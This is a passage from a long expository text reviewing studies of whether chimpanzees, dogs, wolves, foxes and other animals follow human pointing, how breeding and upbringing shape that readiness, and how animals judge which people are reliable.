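Melis and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees can understand helpful pointing but pay little attention to people while looking for food, unless those people are rivals. Their result is good evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, because these apes had no special upbringing and followed a point that ended well short of the box. It is weaker evidence that inattention alone explains why apes fail to use helpful pointing. The sanctuary apes in the earlier study had looked where the man pointed and still sometimes chose the other bowl. The experimenter in Leipzig had also called the ape's name, without success. Food grunts may both attract a chimpanzee's attention and signal that the gesture is about food, which Tomasello thinks chimpanzees fail to grasp. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that they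 cannot separate these effects.

### Barriers and upbringing

Some researchers think the whole contrast between dogs and apes comes from how people have raised and tested them. *Ontogeny vs. phylogeny in primate/canid comparisons* (Clark, Elsherif and Leavens, 2019) collected 71 studies that used the object choice task with pointing, covering 2,064 dogs and 470 primates, most of them great apes.

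Experimenters usually test apes through a cage or window for safety. Clark and colleagues found that 99 per cent of the primates had a barrier between them and the experimenter, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the dogs. About 91 per cent of the dogs also had a history of living in close daily contact with people, compared with 6 per cent of the primates.

Barriers can lower scores. Kirchhofer and colleagues tested some dogs behind a barrier, and those dogs did significantly worse than the others. In another study, described by Clark and colleagues, a fence between the dogs and a person who tapped the correct container reduced the dogs' success by 31 per cent. Nobody can use the existing data to test whether primates do better without a barrier, because only three of the primates, all infant chimpanzees, were tested without one.

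Other differences in procedure should have helped the apes, because points are generally easier to follow when they are near the container or held until the animal chooses. About 84 per cent of the primates saw near points, compared with 26 per cent of the dogs, and 90 per cent saw held points, compared with 42 per cent. The spacing of the containers may have hurt the apes, since some do better when the containers are further apart, and they were typically 58 centimetres apart for primates and 155 for dogs. But the Leipzig and Ugandan apes had widely spaced containers and still failed with an ordinary point.

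The review by Clark and colleagues establishes that most published comparisons cannot support the claim that dogs evolved a skill that apes lack. The researchers also argue that species differences disappear once animals are matched for experience and procedure, but their data do not establish this. In the analyses of same-side and far points, for example, every animal with close human contact was a dog, and nearly all those with occasional contact were primates, so comparing the two groups cannot show whether contact or species made the difference. Clearer evidence that contact matters comes from comparisons within a species, as dogs that had seldom dealt with people scored worse than pet dogs.

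### Apes raised by people

The most direct way to test the effect of upbringing is to study apes that grew up with humans. In 1994, Call and Tomasello compared two orangutans, one raised among people and one in an institution. According to Clark and colleagues, the human-reared orangutan was much better at pointing and at understanding when others pointed. In 2010, Lyn and colleagues found a similar advantage for apes raised with intensive human contact.

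Some of these apes also learned to respond to human language. Hopkins and colleagues describe Kanzi, a bonobo who carried out spoken instructions such as "Put the mushrooms in the cabinet" and understood more of them than a two-year-old child did. Gua, an infant chimpanzee, closed doors and fetched objects when people pointed and told her to.

Most of these examples involve instructions. An ape that fetches what someone points to has learned to do what people want, but it may not expect them to volunteer useful information. Herrmann and Tomasello suggest that apes with long human experience could also pass the object choice task by treating the cue as a command, which is one explanation of how dogs pass it. Following such a command would still count as trust.

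Upbringing seems to matter more for some kinds of pointing than for others. Melis and colleagues discuss a 2022 study of 138 chimpanzees that found no effect of upbringing, but the experimenters placed their fingers right beside the target. Clark and colleagues likewise found no detectable effect of human contact among primates when the pointing hand was near the target. Experience with people may matter more when the hand is farther from the container and only the gesture links the two, though few human-reared apes have been tested this way.

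### The cost of ignoring help

The friendly experimenter in Leipzig pointed to the right cup every time. In the rule for when to follow a cue, this means r = 1, and q = 0.5 because an ape choosing alone would succeed half the time. An ape that always followed her would have found ten pieces of banana in ten trials, but the average ape found between five and six.

The apes had enough information to correct this. With two cups, even a wrong choice shows that the person was right, because an empty cup means the food is under the other one. The apes had also been through dozens of similar trials in earlier experiments, but they did no better in the second half of the test than in the first.

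Ignoring pointing gestures may be sensible among chimpanzees. A rival who knows where food is has little reason to reveal it, so its signals about food deserve little weight. But a rival that reaches for food and fails to get it reveals the location unintentionally, and an observer can use that information without trusting the rival. An ape that learns only from what others reveal unintentionally is hard to deceive, but it gains nothing when a person points to food to help it.

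Reading a cue and expecting its sender to help are separate abilities, so an animal that reads cues well can still miss food because it doesn't expect help. It is uncertain how much this explains the apes' failures, since poor attention or a habit of choosing one side would also make them miss the food.

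## Breeding, early life and the readiness to rely on humans

Apes often miss food because they ignore a person's helpful pointing gesture, but many dogs follow one before they have had much chance to learn whether people are reliable. Bray, Gnanadesikan and colleagues (2021), in *Early-emerging and highly heritable sensitivity to human communication in dogs*, tested 375 eight-week-old puppies. On the first trial, about 70 per cent went to the cup a person pointed at.

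This readiness could have three sources. Over generations, selection can favour animals that fear people less or pay more attention to them. Contact with people during a sensitive period, a stretch of early life when experience has unusually lasting effects, can lead a young animal to accept humans as company. An animal of any age can also learn that going where people point brings food. All three have shaped most puppies, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

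### Foxes bred for tameness

The best-known experiment on selection began in the Soviet Union in 1959, when Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. He put a hand into each fox's cage and bred from the animals that reacted with the least fear. Within ten generations he had foxes that sought human attention. Other foxes on the farm, bred without this selection, served as a comparison.

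Belyaev did not select foxes for following gestures, so if the tame foxes were good at it, the skill could be a by-product of reduced fear, and dogs might have acquired it in the same way. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes how Hare and colleagues tested this in 2005. They compared 11 young foxes from the tame line with 11 dog puppies, all two to four months old and with little experience of people. The experimenter pointed to and looked at one of two bowls until the animal chose. Foxes and puppies did equally well, both finding the food well above chance. Neither group improved over 18 trials, and the foxes could not find the food reliably without the gesture.

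Foxes from the unselected line also followed the point more often than chance, although less often than the tame ones. In another test that may explain this difference, a person touched one of two toys in front of a fox's pen. The tame foxes then tended to play with that toy, while the unselected foxes showed no such preference. When an object, rather than a person, moved the toy, the two lines no longer differed. The unselected foxes could evidently notice which toy had moved, but the presence of a human seems to have put them off. This fits the by-product account, in which selection against fear let the foxes use an ability they already had.

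Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the foxes Belyaev bred for tameness to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s. Popular accounts often say instead that he turned wild foxes into tame ones in ten generations. Most wild foxes would not breed in captivity, and experts of the time linked docility to having more young. By the time a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928, the farm foxes were already unusually friendly. Belyaev then favoured exceptionally calm ones as founders. When he tried a similar experiment with wild river otters, few bred and he gave up.

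Lord and colleagues mainly criticise the "domestication syndrome", the idea that selection for tameness also produces floppy ears, curled tails and patchy coats. A published reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but considers their criteria for the syndrome too strict. For the study of trust, the foxes' origins matter more than the syndrome. Belyaev's foxes changed quickly because the population already contained calm animals to breed from. The experiment is still good evidence that selection can make a population readier to approach people, but it does not show how long that would take with wild animals.

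The foxes' origins also weaken the by-product account somewhat. Lord and colleagues note that both lines were small enough for chance alone to produce large genetic differences between them. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in tameness, because Belyaev selected for tameness in every generation. It could more plausibly explain the difference in the use of gestures, because nobody selected for that and Hare and colleagues could compare only one tame line with one unselected line.

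### Dog and wolf puppies

In *The Domestication of Social Cognition in Dogs*, Hare, Brown and colleagues (2002) found that wolves that had grown up with humans did worse than dogs, while puppies a few weeks old did well even with little human contact. They therefore proposed that selection during domestication gave dogs social skills for communicating with people, an idea researchers now call the domestication hypothesis. Critics replied that the wolves and dogs had faced different testing conditions. When Udell and colleagues tested both under the same conditions in 2008, the wolves did better.

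In 2021, Salomons and colleagues published a larger comparison, of 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies, in which they deliberately gave the wolves more human contact. People cared for the wolves for 12 or 24 hours a day from the age of 10 or 11 days. The dogs stayed with their mothers until about six weeks and with their littermates until about eight, then moved in with families. The dogs still followed gestures better and were about 30 times as likely to approach a stranger, which suggests that contact with people isn't enough to produce these behaviors. The two species did equally well on a memory test in which they had to find food they had seen someone hide.

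Hansen Wheat, van der Bijl and Wynne (2022), in *Rearing condition and willingness to approach a stranger explain differences*, reanalysed data from a pointing test given to dogs and wolves. Of the 31 dogs tested, 18 were older and had already moved into human homes, and only these 18 did significantly better than the wolves. Hansen Wheat and colleagues also found that willingness to approach a stranger predicted success as well as species did, and concluded that there was no need to credit dogs with better communicative skills.

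In *Response to Hansen Wheat et al*, Salomons, Smith and colleagues (2023) looked separately at the 13 puppies that still lived with their littermates. Each animal had six trials with a pointing gesture and six in which the experimenter marked the correct bowl with an object.

| Group | Animals | Age | Correct with point | Correct with marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs still with littermates | 13 | 7.6 weeks on average | 70.5% | 85.9% |
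| Wolves of similar age | 5 | 8.4 weeks on average | 60% | 56.7% |
| Older wolves | 13 | 12 weeks | 57.7% | 56.4% |

Five wolves are too few for a useful comparison, so Salomons and colleagues relied on the older wolves. The difference on the marker task is large and very unlikely to be chance. The difference in pointing is much less certain. It only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance in a test that counted only differences in the predicted direction, and would have missed it in a test that counted both directions. But seven of the 13 young dogs got at least ten of the 12 trials right, and none of the 26 wolves of any age did.

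Salomons and colleagues also doubt that fear of strangers explains the wolves' scores. An animal has to approach the experimenter to choose either bowl, so reluctance to approach should not make it choose the wrong one. The wolves had also passed the memory test in the same setting. These are good arguments against the simplest version of the fear explanation, but a nervous animal may watch the bowls well enough to remember where food went and still avoid watching a stranger's hands. Salomons and colleagues accept that their data cannot separate the effects of species and willingness to approach, because nearly all the bold animals were dogs. Hansen Wheat and colleagues had found the two explanations equally good, which is a reason to leave the question open.

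Neither side disputes that the dogs were far more willing to approach. Another 12 wolves produced no data because unfamiliar people made them too nervous, even though they were hand-raised. Hand-raised wolves generally stay wary of strangers even when they are at ease with the people who raised them. Dogs trust new people much more readily, and this is hard to attribute to upbringing because the wolves had more contact with humans.

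### Inherited differences among puppies

Bray and colleagues looked for genetic effects within a single population. Their 375 puppies came from Canine Companions, an American organisation that breeds and trains service dogs, and the researchers knew how closely the puppies were related. If close relatives score more alike than distant ones, and a shared upbringing does not account for it, genes probably contribute to the differences. Geneticists express this contribution as heritability:

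h² = V_A / V_P

Here V_P is the total variation in a trait among the animals, and V_A is the part that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. Bray and colleagues estimated that V_A was over 40 per cent of V_P, both for following a pointing gesture and for how long a puppy looked at a person who was talking to it. The figure describes how much of the variation between puppies is inherited, not how much of any one puppy's skill comes from its genes, and it could change in a population raised differently.

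Heritability also indicates how quickly breeding can change a trait. The expected change in one generation is R = h²S, where h² is the heritability and S is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the population average. Suppose puppies choose correctly on 70 per cent of trials on average, and a breeder uses only parents that averaged 80 per cent as puppies. With a heritability of 0.4, their offspring should average about 74 per cent if they grow up in the same conditions.

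It is less clear what the puppies inherited. Cimarelli and Range (2022), in *Is dogs' heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, point out that the experimenter kept a finger close to the correct cup until the puppy chose, so local enhancement could explain the puppies' success. Heritability was below 20 per cent for the other three measures, including a task in which the experimenter left a yellow block beside the cup. A special sensitivity to human communication should have influenced the pointing and block tasks in much the same way. The pointing task always came second, when the puppies may have been tired, so Cimarelli and Range suggest that the puppies might have inherited differences in how long they can pay attention. The inherited difference could also be in boldness.

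They also question how inexperienced the puppies were. The University of Arizona's *Puppies are Wired to Communicate With People, Study Shows* (2021) says they had had little one-on-one interaction with humans. But people had handled them every day, and their breeders had been asked to begin an early stimulation programme on the fifth day of life. The puppies did not improve during the test, so they probably weren't learning the gesture there, but they could have learned something about hands beforehand.

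Zachary Silver, then a graduate student at Yale, told Axios in *Dogs understand social cues from early age, study finds* (2021) that the result suggests humans actively selected for this ability early in dog domestication. Heritability in one modern breeding programme cannot establish that. Strong selection in the past would, if anything, tend to reduce the genetic differences that heritability measures.

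### Early contact and reward

Monique Udell and Clive Wynne have long argued that researchers underrate experience. Under their Two Stage Hypothesis, an animal must first meet people during a sensitive period, so that it accepts them as companions. It must then learn, at any age, that the position and movement of human limbs can lead it to things it wants. In their account, evolution still affects how easily an animal accepts people and how readily it learns from them.

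Some animals that people never domesticated, including wolves, African elephants and fruit bats, can follow human cues after early contact with people, according to Hansen Wheat and colleagues. In *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, Gácsi and colleagues (2009) found that hand-raised wolves followed near points as well as dogs did at eight weeks, although the wolves struggled and bit more and took longer to make eye contact. At four months, dogs were markedly better at following a brief point from a distance. Wolves can at least partly catch up as they get older. Lyn and colleagues (2024), in *Pointing on the Other Side*, cite a study in which hand-reared wolves performed at chance at four months and significantly better at eight months.

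Dogs can also learn a new gesture quickly. *Point Topography and Within-Session Learning Are Important Predictors* (Udell, Hall and colleagues, 2013) describes earlier experiments in which about 93 per cent of shelter dogs at first failed to follow a brief point from more than 50 centimetres away. With practice, shelter and pet dogs could learn such difficult gestures, often in fewer than 15 trials. Dogs even learned to go to the container opposite the one a person pointed at when the opposite one held the reward. A little experience can therefore reverse a dog's response to a particular gesture, whatever readiness the dog inherits.

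Udell and colleagues then tested whether dogs learn during the experiments. They gave pet dogs nine pointing gestures, from a finger resting on the container to a brief point from half a metre away. Dogs that started with the easiest gestures did better on the hard ones than either dogs with no practice or dogs that started with the hardest. They apparently learned something from the easy gestures that they could apply to the hard ones.

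A more recent study by Lyn and colleagues provides only weak evidence that dogs learn during testing. It tested shelter and pet dogs in the southern United States, and 8 of the 11 dogs that failed their first ten trials did better in their last ten. But dogs chosen for a low first score will tend to score higher next time even if they learn nothing, because bad luck probably contributed to the first score. The dogs as a whole did not improve. Shelter and pet dogs performed about equally well with the same gesture, which suggests that living closely with a family is not essential.

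The learning account is hardest to reconcile with the wolf puppies that had human company all day and still did worse than young dogs, despite having more opportunities to learn what hands indicate. Udell and Wynne can reply that fear or lack of interest kept the wolves from learning, but then an inherited difference in attitude to people explains much of the result. The fox research suggests that breeding and early contact may not be separate causes. According to Lord and colleagues, the tame foxes differ genetically from the unselected ones in the timing of their sensitive period for socialisation. Selection may therefore have made the foxes readier to trust people partly by changing the age at which contact with people most affects them.

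Dogs very probably inherit a stronger tendency than wolves to approach and watch people, and build on it to learn a good deal about particular gestures. The remaining disagreement is over whether they also inherit a specific talent for understanding gestures. This is uncertain, and most of the findings can be explained without one.

### Cooperation inherited from wolves

Wolves cooperate to raise their young, hunt and defend territory. Friederike Range and Zsófia Virányi therefore doubt that dogs needed to evolve a new capacity for cooperation. In *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation* (2015), they propose the Canine Cooperation Hypothesis, that the ancestors of dogs already had the necessary tolerance and attentiveness towards one another. Domestication may mainly have made it easier for dogs to accept humans as partners. To test this, they raise wolves and dogs in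 the same way at the Wolf Science Center in Austria and compare how the animals interact with each other and with people.

In one of their tests, two animals must pull opposite ends of a rope at the same time to bring a tray of food within reach. Pairs of wolves can be highly successful at this. The group later studied cooperation with human partners and stated its conclusion in the paper's title, *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans*. If this difference holds generally, domestication changed the dog's role in the partnership more than its ability to cooperate. Hansen Wheat and a colleague also found that some eight-week-old wolf puppies would fetch a ball for a stranger without training.

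Whether wolves form the same kind of bond with people is less certain. Hansen Wheat and colleagues reported in 2022 that hand-raised wolves behaved towards their handler much as dogs do when a stranger comes in and the handler leaves and returns. *Comment on “Human-directed attachment behaviour in wolves”* (2023), a critical letter, notes that this finding appears to contradict earlier evidence that domestication changed dogs' attachment to people.

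*Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* reports that puppies of six to seven weeks already look at people in ways that may be attempts to communicate. It also reviews several studies in which dogs looked at humans more than identically raised wolves did. Wolves may look less in some tests because they keep working on the problem longer. Still, the pattern suggests that domestication changed how much dogs attend to people, even if it built on cooperative abilities that wolves already had.

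### Who chose the parents

Natural selection can make animals more or less ready to trust people, depending on how much trust benefits them. If following people usually leads to harm, the animals that follow them leave fewer offspring, and later generations become warier. Breeding by humans weakens this link because the breeder decides which animals reproduce, so a trusting animal can leave many descendants even if trust hasn't benefited it.

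Belyaev selected foxes that stayed calm when a hand entered the cage, but fear of a hand would protect a fox from a person who meant it harm. His foxes became less afraid without any evidence that people had become safer. On the Canadian fur farms, docile foxes had bred well in captivity, which suited farmers who needed more foxes to kill for their pelts.

In *Ontogeny and Heritability of Cognitive and Behavioral Traits Linked to Success*, MacLean and Bray (2019) studied the inheritance of traits, including the use of human signals, to learn which dogs succeed in military work. MacLean has also suggested that people might one day use genetic information to identify promising litters of service dogs before they are born. Dobos and Pongrácz (2024), in *You talkin’ to me?*, report that breeds developed for close cooperation with people learn more effectively from a human demonstrator than breeds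 developed to work independently. We would expect this difference if people bred dogs for responsiveness where their work required it.

Some of the dog's trust may have evolved without deliberate breeding. Wolves that tolerated people may have found food around human camps and left more young, in which case their readiness to approach reflected a real benefit to them. Nobody knows how much of the modern dog's trust dates from that stage. Breeders' interests can also coincide with the animal's, since a service dog in poor health is of little use to its handler. But a puppy that follows a stranger's pointing finger on the first trial inherited that readiness partly from animals that people selected for their own purposes. The puppy knows nothing yet about the stranger, and its trust is evidence of what those people wanted from dogs.

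## How animals judge which humans to rely on

A puppy that follows a stranger's pointing finger soon finds out whether there is any food. If it remembers the result, it can adjust its inherited trust to suit that person. Keeping such a record is the simplest safeguard available to a weaker partner, because the animal doesn't need to know why a person gives right or wrong cues.

### How a track record changes an estimate

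Suppose an animal starts with no opinion about a person, so that every level of reliability is equally likely as far as it can tell. After n cues, of which k were right, the estimated chance that the next cue is right is

r = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Before the first cue, the estimate is 1/2. Four correct cues raise it to 5/6, or about 83 per cent. If the next two are misleading, it falls to 5/8, or about 63 per cent.

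How much this matters depends on what the animal has to lose. In the earlier example with two cups, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, the animal does better by following the person than by guessing if the loss from a misleading cue is less than (r − 0.5)/(1 − r) times the value of the food. That limit is twice the food's value at r = 5/6, but only a third of it at r = 5/8. At the lower reliability, the animal should still follow the person when the only risk is missing a snack, but no longer when it could get hurt.

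The formula gives old and new cues equal weight, which makes sense only if the person's reliability stays the same. If it changes, recent cues should count for more. An animal that remembered only the last two cues, both misleading, would estimate the person's reliability at 1/4, so it would do better to choose the other cup.

### Dogs that people have misled

Takaoka, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Do dogs follow behavioral cues from an unreliable human?*, tested whether pet dogs stop following a person who has misled them. In phase 1, an experimenter pointed to whichever of two containers held food. In phase 2, the experimenter showed the dog what was in both containers and then pointed to the empty one. In phase 3, the experimenter pointed correctly again, as in phase 1. Most dogs followed the point in phase 1, but far fewer did so in phase 3. In a second experiment, a new person did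 the pointing in phase 3 and the dogs followed it, so they had not simply lost interest in the task.

The dogs changed their behaviour after the experimenter had misled them only twice, according to Schmid, Karg and colleagues (2017) in *Great apes are sensitive to prior reliability of an informant*. Two correct cues and two misleading ones put the person's estimated reliability at 1/2, which makes following that person no better than guessing. But the dogs' response to the new person does not fit a starting estimate of 1/2, which would have given them no reason to follow a stranger. Dogs seem to start by trusting people and then adjust for each individual.

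In other experiments, dogs have been much slower to learn. Kundey, De Los Reyes and colleagues (2010), in *Domesticated Dogs' (Canis familiaris) Response to Dishonest Human Points*, had a person stand behind the wrong container and point at it until the dog chose. When the food was out of sight, dogs kept following the misleading point through two blocks of six trials. Their choices did not depend on whether the person was their owner or a stranger, although they more often refused to choose when a stranger misled them.

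The researchers then gave eight other dogs 24 trials with clear containers, so the dogs could see the food while the person pointed to the empty container. The dogs began to choose correctly more often than chance after about 12 trials. For the last six trials, the researchers made the containers opaque, and the dogs went back to following the point.

By then the person had been wrong 24 times out of 24, for an estimated reliability of 1/26. The dogs should have gone to the other container, since with two options a person who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. Perhaps they had learned only to go to food they could see, and nothing about the person. A sustained point may also be unusually hard to resist. Another eight dogs saw a person point briefly to the wrong container, and they still found the food more often than chance once it was hidden. The groups were small,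 so it is hard to be sure.

In *What's the point?*, Pelgrim, Espinosa and colleagues (2021) gave dogs a choice between two women with different records of accuracy. The dogs first met each woman separately and watched her place a treat. One woman always pointed to the treat and the other to the empty place. Then the women sat side by side, hid a treat behind a screen, and pointed to different cups. Over 12 of these trials, 16 dogs chose the previously accurate woman's cup 56 per cent of the time, which could easily be chance.

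The researchers suspected that the screen and the presence of two people had confused the dogs. They let 22 other dogs get used to the screen beforehand and used clear dishes while the dogs got to know the women. These dogs chose the accurate woman 58 per cent of the time, statistically better than guessing. The two groups' scores are so close that the extra preparation may have made little difference, although Pelgrim and colleagues regard the first result as a failure and the second as a success. A dog would score 58 per cent if it used the women's records on 16 per cent of trials and guessed on the rest.

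The women wore different coloured T-shirts, so the dogs could have learned to link one colour with food. Pelgrim and colleagues think this is unlikely, because dogs usually need more trials to learn such a link and these dogs did not improve during the test. A dog that relied on shirt colour would be just as well protected, as long as the women never swapped shirts.

In another of their experiments, each dog met only one woman and saw where she put the treat before she pointed. The 19 dogs with a misleading woman still found the treat on 66 per cent of trials. This is evidence against the strictest version of the command account, in which dogs always obey pointing. But the dogs did not ignore her more as the trials went on, though they should have if they had been keeping a record. Fifteen of the 19 ignored her on the first trial and 10 on the last, a decline that could be due to chance.

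### Whether distrust carries over

A person's track record is more useful if the animal can apply it to new situations. For example, if a person misleads a dog by pointing, the dog would do well to be suspicious when the same person tries something else.

*Nonverbal Rationality?* (Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 39 dogs, 21 pigs and 36 two-year-old children could recognise an unreliable person. A reward lay behind one of two screens. One person always indicated the right screen, and another did so only half the time. Both people first signalled by crouching behind a screen, later by lifting a container above it, and finally with a sound from behind it. Subjects that had recognised the second person as unreliable should have been warier of that person from the first time each new signal was used.

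None of the three groups behaved this way. They followed both people about equally, and followed both less as the experiment went on. In later tests where subjects had to choose between the two people, they chose the reliable one 49.8 per cent of the time. Each person had given 16 cues by then, so the formula would estimate reliability at 17/18 for the reliable person and 1/2 for the other.

The animals had little reason to tell the two people apart. The unreliable person was right as often as a random guess, so ignoring them would not have earned more food. Choosing the reliable person did earn more food in some later tests, but each animal had only six such choices. The researchers had also trained the dogs to follow the first action and excluded those that did not, which left a rather trusting group.

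The animals could check before choosing by looking through a small gap in each screen. The dogs did this on only 111 trials in total. Across all subjects, 44 per cent of the looks came after a cue from the unreliable person, so there is no sign that they checked more often after that person's cues.

Schmid and colleagues describe a similar limit in wild vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for different predators. Monkeys that had learned to ignore one individual's false leopard alarms still reacted fully when the same individual gave an eagle alarm. Heeding even a caller with a poor record may be sensible, because a monkey loses some feeding time if it responds to a false alarm but could die if it ignores a real one.

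Schmid and colleagues tested 33 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans at Leipzig Zoo. A familiar experimenter looked under one of two cups and made sounds like a chimpanzee's food call. In the reliable condition the cup held food, and in the unreliable condition it was empty. Afterwards he turned to look at an object behind a barrier, and the researchers recorded whether the ape turned its head the same way or moved to see behind the barrier.

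Every ape went through both conditions. The 18 that began with the reliable condition followed the man's gaze less once he became unreliable, but apes generally lose interest in a person's gaze over time. The 15 that began with the unreliable condition turned their heads about as often in both. If loss of interest were the only cause, gaze following should have declined similarly in both groups, so Schmid and colleagues conclude that his record also had an effect. But in the first condition each ape experienced, those that saw him being reliable did not follow his gaze significantly more than those that saw him being unreliable. This is the cleanest comparison because his behaviour had not yet changed, and without a significant difference there, the evidence is only suggestive.

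Three chimpanzees never reached the gaze test. After eight sessions with the unreliable experimenter, they still chose the empty cup he indicated on more than six of eight trials. An ape that chose the wrong cup still got the food after a short delay, so the chimpanzees had less reason to stop following his cues.

Chimpanzees seem to be much better at judging physical evidence. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) let chimpanzees in a Ugandan sanctuary choose a box that might contain food, gave them a further clue, and let them choose again. ScienceAlert reports that seeing an apple counted as strong evidence, while a rattle or a few crumbs counted as weak. The chimpanzees kept their first choice if the new clue was weaker than the evidence for that choice, and switched if it was stronger.

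Chimpanzees could also stop relying on a clue when new evidence undermined it. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes an experiment in which a chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box and could assume it was an apple. When the experimenter pulled a stone out of that box, the chimpanzee switched to the other one. This ability is much of what an animal needs to keep track of which people mislead it, but the experiment did not test whether the chimpanzee would trust that person less the next time.

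### Judging who knows

An animal learns a person's track record only after taking some risks. It could avoid those risks if it could tell from the start who is in a position to know. Johnston, Huang and Santos (2018), in *Dogs do not demonstrate a human-like bias to defer to communicative cues*, tested whether dogs can do this. One woman, the Knower, faced forward while an assistant hid a treat behind a screen. Another, the Guesser, turned her back. Then each woman pointed to the cup in front of her, and the Knower was always right. The women swapped roles between trials, so the dogs could not succeed by learning to follow one particular woman.

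The dogs chose the Knower's cup on 58 per cent of trials. With only 20 dogs in this group, the result fell just short of statistical significance. In a second experiment, 40 dogs saw the women either point to the cups or grasp them, and chose the Knower's cup on 55 per cent of trials, again just short of significance. When the women in the first experiment placed wooden blocks on the cups instead of pointing, dogs chose the Guesser's cup more often, perhaps because she had just caught their attention by turning round.

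Earlier studies found that dogs prefer the Knower, so they may have some ability of this kind. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that dogs could also manage this with a simple rule, such as following the person who did not turn round. Either way, this preference protects dogs only from ignorant people. Someone who means to deceive a dog usually knows exactly where the food is, so the preference would make that person more convincing.

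### Reputation

An animal can also learn about a person by watching how they treat others, without taking the risk itself. Researchers call this eavesdropping, and they call a judgement based on someone's past behaviour a reputation.

In *Do dogs form reputations of humans?*, Jim, Belfiore and colleagues (2025) tested 40 pet dogs in Vienna. Twenty of them watched two women deal with another dog. The generous woman fed it a piece of sausage, while the selfish one told it in an unfriendly tone that it couldn't have any and turned away. Each woman did this six times. The other 20 dogs saw the women go through the same motions without a dog. All 40 also dealt directly with a different pair of women, six times each, and then had 12 chances to choose between them.

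The dogs did not prefer the generous woman, whether they had watched her or dealt with her directly, and older dogs did no better than younger ones. Three dogs had a clear preference after direct experience, one of them for the selfish woman. Chance would produce one or two such cases among 40 dogs. Fifteen dogs tended to keep going to the same side of the enclosure, possibly because the right side had more shade, but excluding them did not change the results.

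Jim and colleagues also review earlier research, which the table summarises.

| Animal | After dealing with the person | After watching the person with others |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Preferred generous, friendly or competent people in some studies but not others | Early studies found a preference, but most later ones did not |
| Cats | No preference for a friendly person over an aggressive one | No preference for a person who helped their owner |
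| Horses | Told people apart by friendliness or skill | Mixed results |
| Asian elephants | No evidence of a preference | No evidence of a preference |

In the early studies of eavesdropping in dogs, the generous person always stood in the same place, so a dog could go back to where it had seen food without judging anyone. Approaching a person isn't always a sign of trust either. In one study, horses watched videos of one person treating another horse well and a second person treating it badly, then touched the second person more. The researchers thought the horses were trying to appease that person.

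Animals may also notice bad behaviour more than good. In one experiment, dogs were more likely to avoid a person who had refused to help someone than a neutral person, but they did not favour a person who had helped. If dogs mainly track whom to avoid, experiments that use kind and mildly unkind people will often fail to detect this. Jim and colleagues suggest this may have happened in their own study, because ethical limits prevented them from doing anything worse than withholding a treat.

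The dogs in Vienna also had little reason to be choosy. They were well fed, and a dog that went to the selfish woman lost only a piece of sausage. Pet dogs may learn to keep trying with people who refuse them, because persistence sometimes works and rarely does harm. Jim and colleagues recommend testing free-ranging dogs, for whom food from people matters more. On present evidence, we cannot rely on pet dogs to avoid a stranger they have seen treat another dog badly.

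### Recognising dangerous people in the wild

Wild animals have more at stake, and some distinguish between people very well. In *Elephants can determine ethnicity, gender, and age from acoustic cues in human voices*, McComb, Shannon and colleagues (2014) played recordings of human speech to elephant families in Amboseli National Park, Kenya. Maasai men sometimes spear elephants there, while Kamba men pose less of a threat. The elephants were more likely to bunch together defensively and smell the air after hearing Maasai men than after hearing Kamba men. They also reacted less to the voices of Maasai women and boys, who rarely hurt elephants.

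Crows can recognize individual human faces. In *Lasting recognition of threatening people by wild American crows*, Marzluff, Walls and colleagues (2010) describe wearing a distinctive mask while they trapped, ringed and released crows around Seattle. Crows then scolded people who wore that mask and largely ignored people in a neutral one, and they still did so 2.7 years later.

Cornell, Marzluff and Pecoraro reported in *Social learning spreads knowledge about dangerous humans among American crows* (2012) that crows that had never been trapped also learned to scold the mask. Some had probably seen the trapping, while young birds learned from their parents. This is a kind of reputation too, but the crows could learn it from other crows' alarm without having to work out what the person had done.

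These findings are compatible with the weak results with pet dogs. The crows had to remember who had caught them, a frightening and unmistakable event, while the dogs had to remember which of two friendly strangers had been right about a treat. The field studies also measured fear, and an animal can recognise enemies well but still choose poorly between helpers.

### When a track record protects an animal

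Judging people by their track record protects an animal only if the animal soon finds out whether a person's cue was right, can recognise that person again, and survives the mistakes it learns from.

In the cup experiments, a dog finds out within seconds whether it was right to rely on a person. It is much harder for a dog to connect a person's behaviour with something that happens weeks later. A dog feels the vet's needle at once but cannot link the visit to the illness it prevented, so it judges the vet more harshly than it should. Delay can also make a dog judge a person too favourably, if the person's actions do harm only much later.

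Recognition fails if a person changes the cue the animal relies on. The crows reacted to a mask, so they would not have recognized a trapper who took it off, and they would have treated a harmless person who put it on as a threat. Elephants that judge people by how their group sounds will be wary of a peaceful Maasai man and may not be wary enough of a Kamba man who hunts. Dogs that had stopped following one person's pointing trusted the next person straight away, so two people could take turns misleading them.

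The most serious limit is that an animal killed by its first mistake learns nothing from it. Others in its group may learn, as the untrapped crows did, but only if they see what happened or can pick up the alarm from those that did. Even when mistakes are not fatal, an animal needs a long record of correct cues to justify a large risk. If the harm from a misleading cue is ten times the value of the food, an animal that starts with no opinion needs 21 correct cues in a row before following is worth the risk. If the harm is a hundred times the value, the animal needs 201.

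An animal can safely collect that many cues only where mistakes do little harm. It then has to assume that the person will behave the same way when more is at stake. That assumption is wrong for a chicken whose farmer feeds it every day until he kills it.

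## Copying human actions and trusting them too far

An animal can learn more by copying a person than by following a pointing hand, which shows it only where something is. Copying can teach it a whole technique, including one it would never have invented, but it may also copy the person's mistakes and any steps that do nothing.

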